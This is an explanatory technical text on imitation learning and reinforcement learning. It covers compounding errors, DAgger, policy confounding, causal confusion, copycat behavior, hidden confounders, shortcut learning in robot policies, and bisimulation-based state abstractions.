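Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, is supervised learning with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as targets. When the policy is used, its own actions determine which states it reaches. A mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has had no training and is more likely to make another mistake.

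In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell derived a bound on the damage. Suppose the imitator chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the imitator's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ and the expert's cost $J(\pi^*)$ satisfy

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, an imitator that recovers immediately averages 0.1 mistakes per episode, while one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake averages about 4.9. Doubling $T$ to 200 raises these averages to 0.2 and 18.8, so the second nearly quadruples. Some problems have this quadratic growth, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

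More demonstrations may not teach an imitator to recover from its own mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart by imitating a human player. Training on more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the player's laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from the controller's mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the imitator did not learn what to do when it was right against one, and it often got stuck there.

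Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training data from the states that the imitator itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy, and ask the expert which action it would take in each state reached.
3. Add these states and answers to the dataset, and train the next policy on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

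With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again.

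In the kart game, Ross and colleagues added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the best version of DAgger traveled an average of 3,030 units through stages about 4,250 units long, far more than behavior cloning. DAgger's disadvantage is that the expert must be available to answer questions throughout training.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

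The $T^2$ bound is based on the error per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead uses the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at least once during an episode. For a deterministic expert, this probability is the same whether the expert or the imitator chooses the actions, because their episodes have the same distribution until the first disagreement. If the imitator departs from the expert in 1% of episodes, it loses at most 1% of the highest possible total reward, however long the episodes are.

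Training with the log loss controls this probability directly. The log loss on one step is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and its sum over an episode measures how improbable the imitator finds the expert's whole sequence of actions. With $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of possible policies, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

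where $J$ now stands for expected total reward and $R$ is its highest possible value. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. The earlier analysis gave quadratic growth in the same setting. The result depends on three conditions:

- The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert's policy.
- The policies must share parameters across time steps, as most neural networks do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log |\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns.
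- The expert must be deterministic. If it acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$.

Under these conditions, asking the expert questions during training cannot improve the bound for every set of policies, though it can help on particular problems. For example, an expert's first action may follow a very complicated rule, while its second action corrects any mistake in the first. DAgger then needs to learn only the second action, whereas behavior cloning has to learn both.

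Foster and colleagues found that in experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the reward lost, as a share of the expert's reward, did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow with length when a network had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex policy for longer sequences.

The first condition fails when the imitator cannot represent the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if some available policy comes within a small squared distance $\epsilon^2$ of the expert's distribution over trajectories, log-loss training can select one whose squared distance is on the order of $T\epsilon^2$. They prove that no training objective that sums per-step losses can avoid this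 factor of $T$ in general. Another estimator avoids it but requires an impractical amount of computation. In robotics, the condition can fail because the expert sees something that the imitator does not. Correlated observations can also mislead the imitator in this situation.

An imitator can exactly match an expert's choice between two buttons, but it can only approximate continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with $T$, even when the expert and imitator are both smooth and deterministic and the system would dampen small disturbances if left alone. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that look the same in the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilize its own system but would destabilize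 the other. An imitator that reproduces the demonstrations well therefore amplifies small errors in at least one of the systems.

In a simulation of such a system, every learned policy eventually did worse than applying no control. The error grew less with diffusion policies, which generate actions through a random process, and less still when these policies carried out several actions before observing the state again. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavior cloning is enough if the expert stabilizes the system and its demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Exponential growth is a worst case, since the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions but its error did not grow exponentially.

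Compounding error remains a practical problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested a form of behavior cloning that excludes misleading inputs. Its success rate relative to the expert was 88.9% in a maze that took about 300 steps and 71.2% in one that took about 700. The rate fell to 30.8% in a third maze that took more than 1,000 steps, but that test also used a humanoid robot instead of an ant-like one, so length may not explain the whole drop.

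### Policy confounding

An agent that learns from rewards can train on the states its own policy reaches, so it does not depend on an expert's data. But as it settles on one policy, it sees fewer kinds of trajectory. Features that were unrelated during early exploration can become perfectly correlated because the agent always takes the same path.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) named this effect policy confounding and illustrated it with an office robot that fetches coffee or photocopies. The robot can reach the coffee machine through a corridor or, by a longer route, through the printer room. Because it always takes the corridor when someone orders coffee, it enters the printer room only when someone has ordered copies. It can therefore learn to make copies whenever it is in the printer room, without keeping track of the order. If the corridor is later blocked, a robot that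 has learned this will go through the printer room to get coffee and return with a photocopy instead.

The correlation exists only because of the robot's policy. Suppose half of the orders are for coffee. Under its usual policy, the robot visits the printer room only for copies. If it chose its route to the coffee machine at random, a third of its visits to the printer room would be on coffee orders, and the order could no longer be inferred from the room.

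The formal definition compares observing a representation with setting it by intervention. A policy $\pi$ confounds a representation $\Phi$ if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \ne R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probability of the next representation, $\Phi(s_{t+1})$. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives at $\Phi(s_t)$ by following its policy. The right side allows every state with the same representation, including those that the policy never visits. If $\Phi$ contains only the robot's location, making copies in the printer room always earns a reward on the left side. On the right side it may not, because the order could be for coffee.

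The habit does no harm on the usual path, where the location is enough to predict the rewards and the next location. A network can therefore drop the order from its representation without losing any reward there. Suau and colleagues prove that a policy confounds a representation whenever the representation works for the states that the policy visits but uses only some of the variables that a representation valid in all states would need.

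This was tested in three small grid worlds. In each, the agent's usual path makes an otherwise necessary piece of information redundant, and the test forces the agent off that path.

| Grid world | Necessary information | What replaces it on the usual path | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The color of a signal at the start, which determines the correct goal | Location, because the agent takes one path after green and another after purple | Ice pushes the agent onto the other path |
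| Key2Door | Whether the agent has the key | Location, because the agent always collects the key before approaching the door | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | The agent's row | Column alone, because the agent always stays in the top row | A sign forces the agent into the bottom row |

The agents in the first two worlds received a record of past observations, so they could have remembered the signal or the key. In the third world, the current observation includes the row, which means policy confounding does not require hidden information.

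Suau and colleagues compared two common training methods over ten runs each. PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy using only trajectories from the current policy. DQN (deep Q-network) keeps past experiences in a replay buffer, so it learns from data collected by a mixture of its earlier policies. PPO's test performance rose with its training performance, then fell as the agent committed to one path. DQN still performed optimally in both training and testing long after it had found the best policy.

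The replay buffer accounts for much of this difference. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN's test performance fell when the buffer held only the latest 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, but not if DQN kept taking 10% of its actions at random. PPO's test performance also held up there when random actions replaced 20% of the agent's choices. Random actions helped in Diversion too, but in Key2Door they were not enough to break the correlation between location and having the key.

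Another test supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers changed only the remembered signal in the PPO agent's input, from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong influence at the end of the upper path, where the agent has to choose a goal. After 100,000 steps, it had almost no influence there and mattered only at the start. The agent had therefore learned to use the signal when choosing a goal and later stopped doing so.

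These environments are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic tasks. They offer it as an explanation for several earlier findings. In Atari games without randomness, agents can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions. Other researchers found agents that used a game's timer or background clouds to choose actions. Policy confounding would produce both patterns, although the original studies did not test for it.

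### A new trajectory or a new environment

Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such detours out-of-trajectory generalization. The test trajectories differ from the usual ones but were already possible in the training environment. The office robot could always have gone to the coffee machine through the printer room. A wet floor, by contrast, would change how the robot moves, and an order for a glass of water would change what earns a reward, so either would create a new environment in the sense used for supervised learning.

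A blocked corridor or a patch of ice also changes the environment, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp. But Suau and colleagues use these changes only to force the agent onto a path it could have taken before.

The two problems have different remedies. If the robot explored the original building more widely, it would encounter coffee orders in the printer room, which would break the correlation. But exploring a dry floor wouldn't teach it to walk on a wet one. For that, it needs data from other environments or an assumption about what stays the same between them. Exploring through random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough random actions can change which policy is best.

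### How the advantage function weakens habits

PPO is a policy gradient method, which means it makes an action more or less likely according to a score. One such score is the action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$, the expected sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the state's average value $V^\pi(s)$ from the action value. Researchers usually prefer the advantage because it makes the updates less noisy. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) found that using the advantage also reduces policy confounding.

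If the agent bases its estimate of $V^\pi$ on a representation $\Phi$, the average covers all the states that $\Phi$ does not distinguish. The advantage then equals

$$A^\pi_\Phi(s, a) = \big(1 - P^\pi(s, a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^\pi(s, a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

where $P^\pi(s, a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often this state and action occur when the agent has the representation $\Phi(s)$, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of all the other combinations that share it. The formula follows from subtracting an average that includes the combination itself. A very common combination makes up most of that average, so little remains after the subtraction. A rare one keeps almost its full difference from the rest.

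Suau calculated the effect for a version of Key2Door in which reaching the door earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The table covers the action of moving right, toward the door, for an agent that is next to the door and represents only its location.

| How often the policy takes the best action | Chance of having the key at this location | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
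|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The action values are 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. An agent trained on these values is strongly pushed to move right when it has the key, but is not pushed away from moving right when it lacks the key. An agent trained on the advantage is strongly pushed away from that action whenever it moves right without the key, from the start of training. Once the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, the usual path has an advantage of only 0.006, so repeating it barely changes the policy. The agent must still occasionally reach the door without the key for this correction to occur, and by then that happens in less than 0.1% of its visits.

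With unlimited samples, both scores would lead to the same average update. In practice, the updates differ because each one uses a limited batch of data, which may contain no visits without the key.

In experiments on the same three grid worlds, agents trained with the advantage did well both on their usual paths and in the tests, while agents trained on action values did poorly in the tests. Both findings held for PPO and for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. Larger batches improved the action-value agents' test results in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

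PPO normally uses the advantage, so these results seem to conflict with its failures in the 2023 experiments. Suau suggests that a common implementation detail caused those failures. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which can make the tiny advantages on the usual path large again. In Key2Door, turning this rescaling on made the agent fail the test.

The agents trained with the advantage also remained sensitive to the key or the signal, as the theory predicts. In the Frozen T-Maze, however, they continued to use several equally good paths, while agents trained on action values settled on one path for each color. More varied data alone would protect against the habit, so the experiment does not establish how much of the benefit comes from weighting rare cases within each update.

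The formula also assumes that the agent estimates $Q^\pi$ from the rewards that follow each full state. If a network estimates $Q^\pi$ from the same limited representation, the result no longer holds in this form. Suau tested only grid worlds designed to produce policy confounding and drew no conclusion about more complex tasks. The advantage function makes these habits less likely but does not guarantee that an agent will learn to use the information the task requires.

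## Imitation learning and causal confusion

In policy confounding, the agent's own habits create the misleading correlation. An imitator can learn one from its expert before it acts at all. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive by behavior cloning from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but the first network drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is already on.

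Suppose a recording has 100 steps and the driver brakes for a pedestrian from step 41 to step 60. The brake light in each image reflects the previous action, so it is on from step 42 to step 61. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only at steps 41 and 61, which makes it 98% accurate. But when a network that has learned this rule drives, the light starts off and only braking can turn it on, so the network never brakes.

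Causal confusion is an imitator's reliance on features that correlate with the expert's actions without causing them. In the recording, the driver brakes in 19 of the 20 steps with the light on. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake as often as before:

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad p(\text{brake} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{light on})) = 0.20$$

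Behavior cloning learns the first probability, but safe driving requires the second.

Most sequential tasks contain features like this light. Each observation depends on the previous observation and action. Situations usually last for several steps, so the expert's current action resembles the previous one and correlates with that action's effects, such as the car's speed. Once the imitator takes over, those effects come from its own actions instead of the expert's, so the correlation changes even though the expert's reasons for acting stay the same.

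A typical symptom is that extra information makes the imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two driving networks, only one of which received the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions against the other network's 3.4, though both figures varied widely.

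### Searching over causal graphs

To study the effect in a controlled setting, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation in five standard tasks: MountainCar (in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Imitators given the previous action had almost no error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward than imitators without it.

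Their remedy is to train a policy for every possible answer to the question of which features the expert uses, then find the right answer by intervention:

1. Describe the observation by $n$ separate features. For images, an autoencoder compresses each frame to 30 or 50 numbers, each intended to capture a different aspect of the scene.
2. Write each candidate causal graph as a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, where a one means that the feature influences the expert's action.
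3. Train a single network on the demonstrations, drawing $G$ at random and setting the features marked zero to zero. The network also receives $G$ as an input, so it learns a policy $\pi_G$ for each graph.
4. Try out some of these policies and choose the graph that does best.

With 30 features there are about a billion graphs, too many to test one by one. The method therefore assumes that each feature contributes separately to a graph's score, so that $p(G) \propto e^{\langle w, G \rangle}$. It draws a graph from this distribution, scores that graph's policy and refits the weights $w$ by linear regression. If runs that use the brake light score lower than runs that ignore it, the light's weight falls and later graphs are less likely to include it.

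The score can come from either of two kinds of intervention. In policy execution, the agent runs $\pi_G$ for a whole episode and records the total reward. In expert queries, the agent collects states by running a mixture of the policies, picks the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. The policies would disagree, for example, when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off.

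On MountainCar and the hopping robot, policy execution identified the correct features and, after only tens of episodes, brought the imitators close to the reward they earned without the added information. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched imitators that used the same kind of compressed images without the added number, and it also improved performance on Enduro. Querying the expert helped on MountainCar and the hopping robot, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. It did not help on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert predicts reward imperfectly.

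The method depends on having separate features. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A later, larger test suggests this is a serious limitation for images. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) applied the method to 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. Without interventions, the method did about as well as plain behavior cloning, and interventions improved it only slightly.

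### Copying the previous action

An imitator can infer the previous action from the indicator light or from two consecutive camera frames, because the change between frames usually shows what the driver just did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except the one where the light changes, but when it controls the car itself, it never drives off.

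Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations reveal past actions. They tested for it on six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. If imitators copy, their actions should be more predictable than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. The prediction error was about five times lower for the imitator than for the expert on a two-legged walker, and almost 40 times lower on a humanoid. More predictable imitators also tended to earn less reward, and some that were trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

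The previous action is often the right next action, so the representation should not lose all information about it. Wen and colleagues therefore train a second network, the adversary, to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the representation and the correct current action $a_t$. The policy learns to predict $a_t$ while making the adversary fail. While the car waits, the adversary can already predict from $a_t$ that the previous action was probably "brake", so removing that information from the representation would not help the policy. When the light turns green, $a_t$ is "drive", and a representation that still reveals "brake" gives the adversary extra information. Training removes only the information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ does not already provide. The method improved performance on a range of these tasks without any expert queries or trials in the environment, but it requires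 knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading feature.

Object-aware regularization (OREO) does not require that knowledge. It first trains an autoencoder that assigns each region of an image to one of 512 codes, and similar objects tend to receive the same code. While the policy learns, OREO switches off each code with probability 0.5, which hides every region with that code. Hiding a whole object forces the policy to learn from the rest of the scene, whereas ordinary dropout hides single units and leaves most of the object visible.

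On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, OREO had a mean score of 105.6% over the 27 Atari games, compared with 73.2% for plain behavior cloning. Hiding random square blocks of the feature map reached 91.7%, so much of the gain does not depend on recognizing objects. In a driving simulator, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with moving obstacles.

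*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* also reports causal confusion in unmodified Pong, where the misleading feature is the game's own score display. A policy trained with the display visible did badly when it was hidden, while a policy trained with it hidden did well either way. Validation accuracy on held-out demonstrations did not track the score in actual play, so it cannot expose such a problem. OREO weakens the policy's reliance on any one object, including those the expert uses, without determining which objects matter.

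### Recent robot policies and their memory

Many newer robot policies are diffusion policies. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on them and found that their actions depended too little on what the robot had just done, the opposite of copying. Policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable from the previous action than the expert was, but diffusion policies were 10 to 100 times less so. The researchers therefore reversed Wen and colleagues' approach and trained the network to predict its past actions along with its future ones, which roughly tripled the average success rate of policies with a long memory.

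Learning to recall the past does not always help an imitation learner. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit code, which requires it to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They added the true number of presses so far as a training target, which should have been ideal. With this target, the network counted better on new expert demonstrations, but on its own attempts its counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%.

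The network had learned to count using cues that are reliable only when an expert is in control. In smooth demonstrations, for example, elapsed time might reveal the count, but it stops doing so after one missed press. Decoding the count from the representation on expert data would therefore give a misleading picture of how well the network counts when it controls the robot. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is coverage, since demonstrations include only a tiny share of the possible histories. Their method uses a vision-language model to select a few key frames, such as those in which the robot presses a button, and hides the other past frames, so the policy receives similar input after a clumsy attempt and a smooth one. On four real-world tasks, its success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative.

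They also found that training the policy to predict the next 50 actions instead of 10 made its memory more reliable when it attempted the task itself. Repeating the last action is a good guess for the next step but not for the next 50, which may be part of why modern policies copy their past actions less.

### What the imitator cannot see

The brake light is an observed nuisance feature, and covering it solves the problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with an unobserved confounder, which affects the expert but is missing from the imitator's input. For example, if a human driver brakes because another car honks, an imitator with only a camera can't hear the honk and may attribute the braking to whatever was in view.

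Hidden influences differ in whether the expert knows about them. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of an airline's ticket prices. The pricing experts know about seasonal events that the records omit. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final price, but the experts do not know these costs when they set the profit margin. The recorded action is

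$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u_t$ is what only the expert knows and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that nobody sees at the time.

The history $h_t$ helps the imitator infer $u_t$, because earlier prices give clues about the season. The best the imitator can do is predict the expert's intended action from $h_t$. But $h_t$ also contains information about the noise, so behavior cloning learns the intended action plus the average noise given that history. This bias remains even with unlimited demonstrations.

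An instrumental variable can remove it. This is a quantity that helps predict the input, is independent of the noise and affects the action only through the input. Shao and colleagues use the older part of the history for this purpose, assuming that noise $k$ steps apart is independent. Averaged over all cases with the same older history $h_{t-k}$, the noise is zero, so the right policy $\pi_h$ satisfies

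$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

Suppose, for example, that the expert's rule is $a = 2s$ and the state is $s = z + \varepsilon$, where $z$ comes from older events and $\varepsilon$ is current noise. $z$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The noise also affects the recorded action, which is $2s + \varepsilon$. Regressing the recorded action on the state gives a slope of 2.5, so the imitator overreacts by 25%. For a given $z$, however, the average state is $z$ and the average recorded action is $2z$, so regressing the average action on the average state gives the correct slope of 2.

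The full method first learns to predict the current history and action from the older history, then fits the policy to these predictions. It outperformed earlier causal imitation methods on a ticket-pricing simulation and on simulated robots. It relies on the strong assumptions that the noise adds to the action and that someone knows roughly how long the noise lasts. If the noise lasts long, the method has to use a history so old that it contains little information about the present state.

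If the causal diagram is known, one can instead use it to work out which inputs are safe. Tagor and colleagues test this on a simulated ant-like robot in a windy maze. The expert knows which way its body faces, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns partly because wind affects both. Under different wind, an imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal. The new methods, which leave out the compass and learn partly from their own attempts, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate over all the tasks. The researchers built the confounding into these simulations, so they knew the diagram exactly, which is rarely possible with a real robot.

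### Books, backgrounds and pooled datasets

Ordinary visual features can also cause confusion on physical robots. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to take a target book from a shelf. The arm was supposed to pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top, and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion occurred more often with one background color. In tests with the white background, which had appeared more often with horizontal pulling, a diffusion policy succeeded in only 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, and that book fell.

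Cupid, the method they used to correct this, estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success. The robot first makes 25 attempts with the trained policy. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 if attempt $\tau$ succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $H$ is its length. The term $\psi$ estimates how much extra weight on one step of the demonstration would raise the log-probability of an action the robot took. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts therefore gets a low score. On the bookshelf task, these were mostly horizontal pulls against the white background. After the researchers removed low-scoring demonstrations and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84% of trials.

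With 25 trials per policy, this is an increase from 11 successes to 21, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the tests used the white background, so they do not show whether the new policy ignores the background or would now fail on another one. A competing method that compared the states in successful and failed attempts attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, and did not identify the background as a cause. The experiment also appears in Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

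Training a policy on many robots and scenes does not necessarily prevent such errors. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three generalist policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulation, they instructed each policy to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently reached for a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

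The structure of the data offers an explanation. Each laboratory has its own rooms, cameras and tasks, with little overlap, so the look of a scene reveals which dataset it came from, and the dataset in turn suggests the task. For two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, Xing and colleagues show that the correlation between viewpoint and task, measured by normalized mutual information, is

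$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each dataset, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each, $C = 0$ and the correlation is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four tasks in each, $C = 8$ and it falls to a third. Even then, the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which half of the tasks is possible. Only overlap between the datasets can remove that clue.

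An experiment with a real robot arm shows the value of overlap. The researchers fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot policy, on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another, then swapped the viewpoints.

| Fine-tuning data | Success with swapped viewpoints | Degree of reliance on the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 20% | 0.6 |
| Plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 55% | 0.15 |
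| Plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 75% | 0 |

The third object helped even though its demonstrations never showed the first two objects from the opposite side. More variety can also hurt. In a simulation, another policy's success on new combinations fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten and each task had its own viewpoint, because the viewpoint alone then identified the task. These experiments are small and do not show which features the large generalist policies rely on.

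A trained policy can also be corrected at inference time. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) compares a policy's action probabilities on the original image with those on a copy where the relevant object is masked. Actions that are just as likely without the object probably depend on the background, so the method favors actions that the object makes more likely. This needs no retraining, but it does require locating the relevant object first.

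### When more demonstrations help

More demonstrations can fix causal confusion if the imitator sees everything the expert uses and the data include moments when the cause and the nuisance feature predict different actions. The braking record has two such moments in 100 steps, so 1,000 similar records have 2,000, and a network that fits them all must use information about the road. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, some imitators that saw the previous action caught up with those that did not, but only with many more demonstrations. Others failed completely at every dataset size tested.

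If the two never disagree, as with one viewpoint per object, further recordings of the same kind add nothing. Statistical tests on the recordings may not reveal the causes either. These tests typically check whether a feature still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. On MountainCar, the two true causes, the car's position and speed, carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance feature carried 0.65. Given the previous step, all three fell below 0.03 bits, which would imply that none of them is a cause. Position and speed follow exactly from the previous step, so they add no information even though the expert relies on them. Invariant causal prediction would not help, since it needs several environments and these demonstrations come from one.

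An intervention is then necessary, and some are much more practical than others. Asking a human driver what to do in a dangerous situation may be impossible, and testing a confused policy by letting it drive is worse, because it may crash. Pfrommer and colleagues intervene only on the starting state, which they set at random. They let the expert demonstrate from there and test which parts of the state are statistically related to the expert's next few actions. They then mask a feature from the imitator if it is unrelated to all of those parts. Under their assumptions, and with enough data for the tests to be reliable, this never hides a feature that the expert uses, though it may leave some nuisance features visible. They demonstrated the method on two simple simulated systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. Like the search over causal graphs, the method requires a representation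 that keeps the features separate.

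## State representations that hold across environments

Unlike an imitator, an agent that learns from rewards can compare observations by what follows them. If two camera images lead to the same rewards and the same later situations whatever the agent does, the difference between them is irrelevant to the task, so a state abstraction can treat them as the same state.

### Block MDPs and bisimulation

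The principle has its simplest exact statement when environments differ only in appearance. In a block MDP, hidden states $s$ determine the transitions $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and the rewards, and the agent receives an observation $x$ drawn from $q(x \mid s)$. Each observation can come from only one state, so the observations fall into blocks, one per state. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several environments that share the states, transitions and rewards but have different observation functions $q_e$. The corridor robot fits the model if its buildings differ only in wall color.

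A perfect representation then exists, namely the map from each observation to its hidden state. The agent has to learn this map from a few buildings without observing the states directly.

Bisimulation defines which states an abstraction may merge. Suppose a robot has to wash the dishes in a kitchen. New wallpaper affects neither its reward nor what happens when it picks up a plate, so two views of the kitchen that differ only in wallpaper are bisimilar. Formally, a division of states into groups is a bisimulation if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

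$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a), \qquad P(G \mid s_1, a) = P(G \mid s_2, a)$$

where $P(G \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state belongs to $G$. The second condition compares groups, not individual states, because the next view of the kitchen will contain the wallpaper too. A map that merges only bisimilar states is a model-irrelevance abstraction. It preserves everything needed to predict rewards under any sequence of actions.

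### Ancestors of the reward

In supervised learning, invariant causal prediction looks for the direct causes of a target. An agent needs to know more than the direct causes of its reward. In CartPole, a standard task where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. But an upright pole at rest and an upright pole swinging toward a fall earn the same current reward and need different actions, so the agent also needs to know the velocities.

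Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that keeping all the causal ancestors of the reward is enough for a state representation to hold across environments. These ancestors are the variables that affect the reward, the variables that affect those variables one step later, and so on. Anything that influences a variable in this set also belongs to the set, so the future values of these variables depend on no variable outside it. The proof assumes that variables affect one another only from one step to the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable that is not an ancestor of the reward.

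When the variables are given and their relations are linear, the following algorithm finds the ancestors:

1. Put the reward on a list of quantities to explain.
2. Take one quantity off the list, and use invariant causal prediction to find the variables that cause it.
3. Add any new variables to the abstraction and to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

In CartPole, the first round would find the position and the angle, and later rounds would add their velocities. Like invariant causal prediction, the algorithm searches slowly and needs varied interventions. If a variable has the same value in every training environment, the data are not enough to determine whether the abstraction should include it.

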